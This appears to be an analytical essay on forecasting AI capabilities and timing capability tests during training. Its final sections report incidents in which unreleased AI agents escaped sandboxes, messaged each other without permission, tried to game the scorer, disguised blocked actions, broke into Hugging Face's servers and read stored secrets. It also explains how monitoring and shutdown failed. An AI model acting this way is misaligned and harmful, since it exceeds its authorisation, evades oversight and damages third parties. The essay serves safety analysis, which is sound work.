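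METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. To find these times, METR hired programmers and timed them, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. One task, speeding up a program for testing financial trades, took about eight hours. GPT-2 could do tasks that took people about two seconds, and GPT-5 could do tasks that took them around three hours. For several years the length doubled about every seven months, and Ho and colleagues note that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024.

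Both rates underestimated a later result, though the faster one was much closer. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about eight months after GPT-5's release, could work for "at least" 16 hours by METR's measure, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Starting from GPT-5's three hours, doubling every seven months gives between six and seven hours by then, and doubling every four months gives 12. METR considered the result to be near the upper end of what its tasks could measure, so the true error could be larger. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

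Longer forecasts are much less certain. Ho and colleagues converted their scale into task length and extended it to October 2028. Their central estimate was 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. A developer also cannot tell from a task length, or from an average score, which 17-week projects a model could complete.

### Better algorithms and forecasts from compute

Many forecasts start with the compute that developers plan to use, one of the few things about a future model that is fairly easy to estimate. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main cause of growth in model capabilities in recent years, although he still thought compute was perhaps the most important resource for AI research. By his account, a forecast based only on compute leaves out that main cause.

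Ho and colleagues' figures give an idea of how much it would miss. They relate a model's ability, A, to its training compute, F:

A = k × log F + b

The constant k, which they estimate at 0.168, is the return to more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If compute grows fivefold in a year, it adds 0.168 × log 5, or about 0.27 units. Better algorithms add about 0.30. The total of 0.57 is close to the observed 0.55 units a year. Slightly more than half of the total comes from algorithms, and a forecaster who held them fixed would miss that part. Kaplan's statement suggests that their share may be even larger.

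Effective compute is meant to correct for improvements in algorithms, but to calculate it, developers need to know how fast algorithms are improving. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, but the three families of models they used gave results ranging from no improvement to 50-fold. A training run of 10^26 FLOP next year might therefore count as anything from 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP by this year's standards. Kaplan adds that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high, so outsiders who fit curves to them may attribute algorithmic gains to compute.

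Loss might seem a better starting point, because it falls when pre-training algorithms improve as well as when compute grows. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 showed. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists figures from Kaplan's article for those two models and two others from OpenAI:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
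|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, but o1 and o3 are more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models.

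Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the size of this effect for 19 reasoning models with public weights. Among models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best public-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent) did not depend on lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. This share is close to the figure for compute, so a forecast from loss or compute alone would miss roughly half of a year's gains.

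Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token without making its models better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* of a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Such a model has infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

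### Offensive cyber ability in 2026

Hacking is a good test of these methods because it is a dangerous ability that someone can name. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's skill in cybersecurity caused widespread alarm. The model also scored well above Anthropic's previous trend on Epoch AI's index, raising the question of whether models had crossed a threshold of scale.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists several other explanations for the fast progress. Anthropic had been behind on the index and may simply have caught up. It may have used an unusually large amount of compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times larger. The model may have learned general agent skills, or AI may have made Anthropic's researchers more productive. These explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic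 brought forward several steps of scaling at once, the next model should show a smaller gain, but if models had learned general agent skills, the fast progress should continue.

The gap between Mythos and earlier models cannot show whether hacking ability jumps with scale. Successive models can differ in size, data, reinforcement learning and the tools that developers connect to them, and any of these could improve hacking. To show a jump, researchers would have to train models of several sizes in the same way and find a sharp rise between neighbouring sizes.

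A developer could in principle have expected some of the improvement. Cyberattacks depend heavily on programming, one of the areas in which Epoch AI found progress speeding up. An exploit either works or fails, so a computer can check it automatically, like the programming and mathematics tasks that suit reinforcement learning. A company that trains a model intensively to write and repair software should therefore expect it to get better at attacking software, even if no one trains it to do so. But the company cannot tell from this when a model will first be able to break into a well-defended system, and a forecast based on an index of average ability would probably put that date too late for a model that is unusually good at code.

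Developers with detailed records of loss still cannot name the abilities they expect. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted in November 2026 that models would gain further transformative abilities when the company's loss reached about 0.68 to 0.70. He wrote "I don't know what those capabilities will be" and added that developers might not yet be testing for them (quoted by Davidmanheim). Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, replied to OpenAI's graph of past losses that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on it.

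Pachocki's prediction is still useful for deciding when to be careful, because a developer that believes the prediction can tighten its protections before its model's loss reaches 0.70.

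## Jumps within one training run, and how often to test

A developer who cannot forecast an ability before training can still test for it during training. How much this helps depends on how quickly abilities appear within a single run. The 2022 graphs of emergent abilities do not show this, because each point is a different finished model. Researchers have therefore tracked individual models from checkpoint to checkpoint. Much of the early work used very small networks, and more recent studies also cover reinforcement learning.

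### Grokking and induction heads

*Grokking*, by Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), reports the best-known late jump. They trained a tiny network, with about 400,000 parameters, on arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. Their clock had 97 hours, and in the most striking case the network had to learn division on it. They trained it on half of all possible problems and kept the other half for testing.

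In fewer than 1,000 training steps (updates of the weights), the network got almost all the training problems right, but it had only memorised them. It showed very little ability on the other half of the problems, which it hadn't trained on, until about step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to master that half. Power and colleagues called this late change from memorising to understanding the pattern "grokking". The rise looks steep on their graph partly because the horizontal axis is logarithmic, which compresses the stretch from 100,000 to a million steps, nine-tenths of the run.

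Grokking also needs particular conditions. Power and colleagues saw it when the network had barely enough data to learn the pattern. With more data, its scores on the training and test problems rose more or less together. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a network with 10.6 million parameters that never grokked. After 1.5 million steps, it still got all 40 unfamiliar sums wrong.

Language models go through at least one real jump during training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads in 34 models over the course of training. An induction head is a part of the network that finds an earlier appearance of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely.

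Olsson and colleagues measured how well a model learns from the text in front of it by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. The difference was under 0.15 nats early in training. It rose to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of the run. Induction heads formed in the same window. Removing these heads from small models took away much of the ability. The evidence is weaker for large models, because the researchers had only 15 checkpoints from each run and could show only that the two changes coincided.

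The window covers one doubling of the training data, so a developer who tested at every doubling could find the ability almost absent at one test and complete at the next. This change was easy to notice because it affected enough predictions to leave a bump in the loss curve. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that learning arithmetic, by contrast, would have only a microscopic effect on that curve. A developer who watches only the loss will therefore miss most specific abilities.

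The timing of a sudden change can still be predictable. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head appears in a simplified network grows with the square of the length of text the network reads at once, so doubling the length makes that time about four times as long. Nobody has a comparable rule for a dangerous ability in a full-sized model.

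### Progress beneath a flat score

Several of these small experiments also showed that a network can improve internally for a long time before its answers get better. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a puzzle. The network sees, for example, a row of 50 bits (ones and zeros) and has to report whether the number of ones among three of them is odd or even, without being told which three. Knowing two of the three doesn't help, because the answer is still equally likely to be odd or even. The score therefore stays near 50 percent for most of the run and then rises sharply.

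Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that training gradually strengthens the network's use of the bits that matter, while both the loss and the error rate stay almost flat. If the network were instead searching blindly until it got lucky, a few runs should succeed almost at once, but they saw none that did in a million trials. Giving partial credit, which smoothed out GPT-3's arithmetic, would not help here because the answers contain no sign of the progress. A tester would have to look inside the network to see it.

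In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add on a 113-hour clock and worked out how it did so. The network had learned to turn each number into an angle and add by rotating, like turning the hand of a clock. They then measured its loss twice, once with only the rotation mechanism kept and once with only that mechanism removed. Both measures changed smoothly well before the network could solve new problems.

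The network first memorised its examples, then built the rotation mechanism, and finally lost the memorised answers. Its test score jumped only in the final phase, after the mechanism had formed. A tester who looked only at the answers would have discovered the ability after the network had already learned most of what it needed.

Nanda and colleagues had to take apart a finished network before they knew what to measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, notes that researchers typically derive such measures at the end of training and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The method could therefore help a developer recognise a known mechanism in its next model, but it offers much less early warning of an ability that no model has had before.

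### Larger models and reinforcement learning

Large language models see most of their training text about once, whereas the networks that grok see a small set of examples thousands of times. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They tested ten evenly spaced checkpoints on mathematics, code, common sense and specialised knowledge.

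They found that the model mastered different groups of training data at different times, rather than improving all at once. Its scores on related test questions rose after a delay, which was longer for harder material. Loss on the training data had already levelled off by then, so it did not predict when the scores would rise. A better guide was how the model routed text through its specialised sub-networks. As its abilities grew, it routed similar passages in increasingly similar ways. Measuring this takes almost no computation and requires no test questions.

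The evidence for sudden leaps within each group is weaker. Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by the checkpoint from which the model always got them right, so each group's score had to reach its maximum at that checkpoint. Ten checkpoints are also too few to tell a leap from a climb that lasted a tenth of the run. The study does support the more modest conclusion that an ability can keep growing after the loss stops falling.

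Reinforcement learning provides clearer examples of abrupt change. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting robots. They invented a programming language for the solutions so that no model could have seen those solutions before. A model with 4 billion parameters failed on one family of puzzles even with 128 attempts at each.

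Ordinary reinforcement learning did not help, because a model that never succeeds receives no reward. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding partly correct programs. The model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, still producing almost no complete solutions. They then rewarded only programs that passed every check. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps, or roughly 350,000 attempts at 768 per step, and then jumped to nearly 100 percent. They saw the same pattern in other models and other kinds of problem.

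*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for such plateaus. A model trained on a mixture of tasks solves the short ones first, and continued practice on those improves skills that the longer ones require. If the next tasks are much harder, the model gets almost no reward on them for a long time and then masters them within a few steps. The theory depends on simplifying assumptions, but it suggests that here, too, the model keeps improving while its score stays flat.

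Not every hard task behaves this way. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that models learned some initially difficult examples smoothly but made no progress on others, even though they consistently received rewards for correct answers on them during training.

Jumps during training therefore do happen, but they are far from universal, and the best evidence for them in language models with billions of parameters comes from reinforcement learning on narrow tasks. Developers can easily watch for a jump on the tasks they train for, because they record the rewards. Training can also produce other abilities as a side effect, and developers have no record of those unless they stop to test for them. For example, a model being trained to repair software might also become skilled at attacking it.

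### Testing checkpoints

To test a checkpoint, staff copy the weights and usually fine-tune the copy, because a partly trained model may not follow instructions well enough to attempt the tasks. They then connect the copy to any tools the test requires and run the test.

The first company policies spaced these tests by effective compute. Anthropic had committed to a test at every fourfold rise, and in 2023 it suggested that more dangerous models might need one at every doubling. In its first framework, from December of that year, OpenAI promised tests "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). Google DeepMind set a sixfold interval in 2024.

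Intervals like these are longer than they seem. If a run takes 100 days and uses compute at a steady rate, the last doubling starts on day 50, the last fourfold rise on day 25 and the last sixfold rise on day 17. A developer that tests at every fourfold rise, and at the end of the run, will use three-quarters of the run's compute between its last two tests. Spacing tests by ratios makes sense for following a scaling law, under which equal multiples of compute bring comparable improvements. But for 75 days, a thief or a careless employee could get access to a model that nobody has tested since day 25.

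### A harmful task with 20 steps

Suppose a harmful task has 20 steps, a model has to get every one right, and its mistakes are independent. Suppose also that its error rate per step halves each time compute quadruples. The last column gives the chance that a tester will see at least one success in ten attempts.

| Compute | Error per step | Success on the whole task | At least one success in ten attempts |
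|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.004% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 20% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 16 | 10% | 12% | 73% |
| 64 | 5% | 36% | 99% |
| 256 | 2.5% | 60% | almost 100% |

A developer who tests at every fourfold rise sees every row. One who tests at every sixteenfold rise sees only every other row, so the success rate appears to leap from 0.004 to 12 percent, or from 1.2 to 36 percent if the tests start one row later. The model improves steadily in both cases, but the wide interval and the all-or-nothing score make the improvement look sudden.

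With ten attempts, even the developer who tests at every fourfold rise has only an 11 percent chance of seeing at least one success in the second row. With 100 attempts, that chance rises to 69 percent.

Suppose that a single 100-day run ends at the fourth row, with a success rate of 36 percent, and that the model becomes dangerous when it succeeds 20 percent of the time. It would reach that point on about day 42. With tests at every doubling of compute, developers would discover this on day 50. With tests at every fourfold rise, they would test the model on day 25, when it succeeds 12 percent of the time, and not again until day 100, 58 days after it became dangerous. With tests at every sixteenfold rise, the delay would be the same, but the previous test would have been on day 6, when the model succeeded only 1.2 percent of the time. These figures assume that a model improves with compute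 during a run as finished models do from one size to the next, which may not be true.

Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, proposed shortening the intervals between tests as a training run approaches the abilities of the best existing model, and stopping the run automatically if a score jumps. In Hillebrandt's example, testing every five days from day 25 would reveal the danger on day 45. Hillebrandt also suggested trying new data or algorithms in a much smaller run first, because their effect is harder to foresee than that of more compute.

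### Margins for what comes later

A safety margin allows for what users and thieves may do after a test, such as finding better prompts, adding tools or fine-tuning the model further. Anthropic's 2023 policy had two kinds of margin. First, it counted a model as dangerous if further fine-tuning, tools and prompting would make it dangerous for less than 1 percent of the training budget, so testers had to try such improvements themselves. Second, it left a sixfold gap in effective compute between the alarm level and danger. This gap was wider than the interval between tests, so training could continue while staff finished a test.

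In the 20-step example, a sixfold margin sets the alarm level at a 1.5 percent success rate, which the model reaches on about day 7. If a tester made ten attempts that day, all ten would fail six times out of seven. With enough attempts, a test on day 25 would almost certainly find a success rate above the alarm level, leaving 17 days to improve security or stop the run.

Testers can get an earlier signal from easier tasks. Anthropic planned to test whether a model might survive and spread on its own by giving it simpler tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half of the tasks counted as a warning. If staff found that a model had already passed the danger level during training, they were to lock down access to its weights at once and consider deleting them.

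### From fixed intervals to judgement

In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval for fine-tuning and tool improvements from three months to six. According to the history of changes in its current policy, the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold margin because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine an exact margin. It kept the fourfold rise in effective compute as a reason to run a full assessment.

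Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, sets its schedule by time instead of compute. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. These deadlines apply to publication, and a training run could begin and end between two reports.

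OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) takes a similar approach but leaves more to the company's judgement. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI selects "an appropriate checkpoint" to assess (quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). This works only if the forecasts are accurate, and the main reason to test checkpoints is to catch abilities that nobody foresaw.

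In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have reached the company's highest danger level for hacking. At that level, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. The company began to rewrite the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. It described its guidelines as early. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

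Other companies' policies vary. METR found in December 2025 that nine of twelve companies had rules about when to test. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy no longer relied on a sixfold interval. It gave the end of a pre-training or post-training run as an example of what might prompt a test, and required a risk assessment for a new model's first release to outside users. Microsoft promised to check for signs of dangerous ability during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment, and at least every six months. Naver, a South Korean company, still called for a test every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold.

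There are good reasons not to schedule tests by compute alone. Anthropic's 2023 policy proposed to track effective compute through measures such as loss, but reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability without lowering pre-training loss. In the experiment with robot puzzles, the whole breakthrough took place during reinforcement learning, where a schedule based on loss might not have triggered any tests. OpenAI's proposal, which would require documentation before a reinforcement learning run could continue, fits this evidence better. But fixed intervals are easier to audit than a company's judgement about when to test. An auditor could check whether a company had tested at every doubling, but would find it much harder to show that the company should have picked a different checkpoint.

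### What frequent tests cost

Anthropic's experience with the three-month interval shows that staff time is a constraint. A serious test may require fine-tuning, a realistic computer network to attack and specialists to judge the results, and a pause in training leaves expensive chips idle. Constant monitoring uses even more computing power. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute. A developer can reduce the burden by running simple automatic tests often and more demanding ones only when the simple tests show a change, as several of the policies propose.

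Quick tests are least reliable on an unfinished model, which may stop a task after a few steps even though it has most of the necessary skill. A bad result on a checkpoint is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, although a good result is strong evidence that it has it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to fine-tune checkpoints before testing them, perhaps with easier tasks and, for more dangerous models, with the full fine-tuning process. METR quotes a similar caution from OpenAI, which treats the result of any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may later achieve.

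More thorough tests are also more dangerous. To find out whether a checkpoint can break into a computer network, staff have to stop it from refusing, give it tools and encourage it to try. The Hugging Face incident of 2026 began with a model under evaluation. A developer that tests every few days will run such tests many times on a model whose abilities it does not yet know.

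## Harm from models that have not been released

Frequent tests of hacking skill are safe only if the model does not act outside the test environment. When researchers argued in 2023 that a model could do serious harm before release, they could cite almost no incidents. By late 2026, companies had disclosed several cases in which their models acted on real websites and computers without permission. In the worst case, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems.

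### Training, testing and internal use

During pre-training, a language model only predicts text and has no way to act on anything. When developers use reinforcement learning to teach it computer tasks, the model writes commands that software carries out in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to limit what the commands can affect. If the sandbox has a flaw, the model can affect real systems while its developers are still training it. Tests of computer skills carry the same risk, because staff run them in sandboxes too.

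A sandbox offers less protection during internal use, which companies usually call internal deployment, because the model needs access to real files and computers to do real work for staff. There can also be a lot of activity to supervise. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, OpenAI used one of its models to review tens of millions of interactions by coding agents inside the company.

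At any of these stages, an employee might misuse the model, or the model might do something that nobody asked for. Access limits and usage logs help against a malicious employee but do little about unrequested actions, which call for secure sandboxes, monitoring, and training that discourages such behaviour. None of the incidents described below involved an employee who intended harm, but this is weak evidence that such misuse is rare, since a company that discovered it would have good reasons not to disclose it.

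### Expectations before the incidents

In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues suggested only that a highly capable model might need evaluation before staff used it as a coding assistant. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) discussed the subject at length in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They expected the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that built them. In one of their scenarios, a company uses a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, to automate AI research, and loses control of the models that follow. In another, a company gains so much from private use of its models that it could accumulate power without outsiders noticing. They wanted companies to extend their safety policies to internal use and to share more information about it. In an essay the same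 year, METR also argued for protections before release.

METR then examined what agents inside the companies could do. In February and March 2026, the participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's findings, reports that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, in which agents run without the company's permission. METR did not think the agents could have kept these going against a determined effort to shut them down.

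### A persistent model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, described problems with an unreleased model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. It often kept trying when a restriction blocked it, whereas earlier models tended to stop and report back to the user.

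In one case, OpenAI staff had the model compete in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only on the company's chat system, but the contest's rules called for entries to be published on a public website. After about an hour, the model found a way past its restrictions and published its entry. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen the idea and used it. In another case, the model tried to get private solutions that other systems had submitted. When an automatic check blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing.

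OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed this behaviour. The company suspended access, built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole session rather than one action at a time. Staff then replayed some of the earlier tasks, and the new safeguards missed only minor violations. OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

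OpenAI saw this as confirming the value of gradual deployment, because a small, closely watched group of users had found problems that the tests had missed. But it also supports the objection that pre-release tests come too late, since the model was already evading restrictions when nobody outside the company could use it. The harm was slight, amounting to the early publication of a research result. Testing and internal use can also overlap. OpenAI described the work on the contest entry as an internal evaluation but reported it among the lessons of internal use.

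### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was then measuring how well the models could exploit software flaws. Most of the activity came from a research model that only a few employees used and that OpenAI never intended to release. About 5 percent came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI also sells, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an outside review by METR and the safety research organisation Redwood Research.

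Each of the test's 898 tasks required an agent to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages through shared software and to reach the internet, where they looked for help with the test.

The trouble had begun two months earlier with accidentally impossible training tasks. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files from the internet, but it had no internet access, and it tried and failed to break through the restriction. On 12 May another agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and began writing their own. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates of the warnings that followed.

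| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access. | Training continued, and so did the messages. |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in a hacking test. | Staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out the shared software. Investigators found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. | Staff took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the known routes. Tests resumed on 7 July. |
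| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials. | Staff stopped the test and, the next day, linked it to the attack on Hugging Face. |

On 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. An agent running on GPT-5.6 copied part of a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. OpenAI (2026) updated its first public statement on the incident to add that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services, using login details already exposed on the internet.

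*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the tool that had raised the June alert. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own models were involved until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began.

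By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down the research model and its close relatives, but staff found one more checkpoint running on 29 July. The agents had gone unnoticed for days but did not withstand a deliberate effort to stop them, roughly as METR had expected in the spring.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to misaligned behaviour. The agents cheated to earn rewards, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another.

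The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of these may have no solution. The 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the message board when staff allowed them more reasoning.

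Training had encouraged some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the set-up to get the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents had probed their surroundings for such flaws more often as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages hardly changed, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

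METR and Redwood read about 1,300 transcripts and came to a similar view of the agents' behaviour. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Within four hours, agents had worked out a general way to produce the hidden answers without solving the tasks. They then spent days trying to make these answers look legitimate, because they had read online that the scorer would also check how they found them. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents found their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores.

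The outside review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the damage, and METR and Redwood did not verify OpenAI's report. The dates of the internal warnings therefore rely on OpenAI's account, although the company had little to gain by inventing warnings it had failed to act on.

Some security experts thought the talk of misalignment was overblown. One told Scientific American that the model had done what it was asked and had "not gone rogue". But in the transcripts, agents sometimes recognised that they were exceeding their task. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, while others declined to take part and called the activity unethical. The damage to Hugging Face was the same whether or not the behaviour counts as misalignment, though the label matters for deciding how to prevent it.

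### Two pauses in training

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It let this work resume gradually. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It cited the incident, the early evidence of Astra's hacking ability and rapid progress in its own research as its reasons.

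OpenAI used the time to strengthen its sandboxes and extend its monitoring. Under the new rules, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

These arrangements partly failed a month later, on 20 September, when an agent practising searches on a stored copy of the web during a training run found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

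OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. In July, eight days had passed between the break-in and the alert that led to its discovery. OpenAI had since become much quicker at noticing trouble, but it still could not reliably stop a model after noticing.

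The wider pause came just after OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. As Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, some agents found developers' keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education. Others reposted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. All of this information was already public.

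### Similar incidents

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed evaluations in which models accessed real organisations. Anthropic had disclosed in April that an internal deployment of its Mythos model gained unauthorised access. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Anthropic found out when the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park. An unnamed OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time.

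### No sign of a sudden jump

The Hugging Face incident shows that a model can do harm before release, but there is little reason to think that an abrupt gain in ability caused it. The research model was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, and an agent running on GPT-5.6 repeated one of the main techniques used in the break-in. The research model differed mainly in its additional training to be persistent and to work with other agents. Its tendency to probe for openings grew over the course of training, and agents first reached the internet more than six weeks before the attack.

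The incident is some evidence of unpredictability, because OpenAI underestimated its models. It had tested the sandbox and thought it secure, but the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody had known about. By early July, however, its staff had seen agents take over internal software during the same kind of test. Anyone who connected this with the earlier reports of internet access could have foreseen trouble when the tests resumed. The people who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were, which was more a failure of communication within the company than of forecasting.

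### What an earlier test could have done

A pre-release test would not have caught the research model, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Running the hacking test earlier would not have been enough, since the agents broke out during that test. An earlier checkpoint might have been too weak to escape, and its failed attempt might have served as a warning. But OpenAI already had similar warnings from its training runs and let the work continue.

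Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote after the incident that release was "just no longer the important barrier for harm", according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. He expected a capable misaligned model to do damage during training or internal tests. Some evaluators took this as a reason to bring in outside testers during training. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, agreed that earlier testing, better sandboxes and better monitoring would help, but doubted people could build a secure container for something much smarter than themselves.

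Monitoring might have made more difference than an earlier test. OpenAI already used automatic monitors to read its models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but it did not run them on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident and making its monitors better at recognising this behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff on call had received one and let the test continue.

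### Missing safeguards and limited damage

OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for serious hacking. It had also left out the instructions and software that steer the models in its products. When it later ran similar tests with ChatGPT's instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often the same models would cause such trouble for ordinary customers. Danger also depends on more than ability, because instructions and surrounding software can greatly change how often a model uses its skills.

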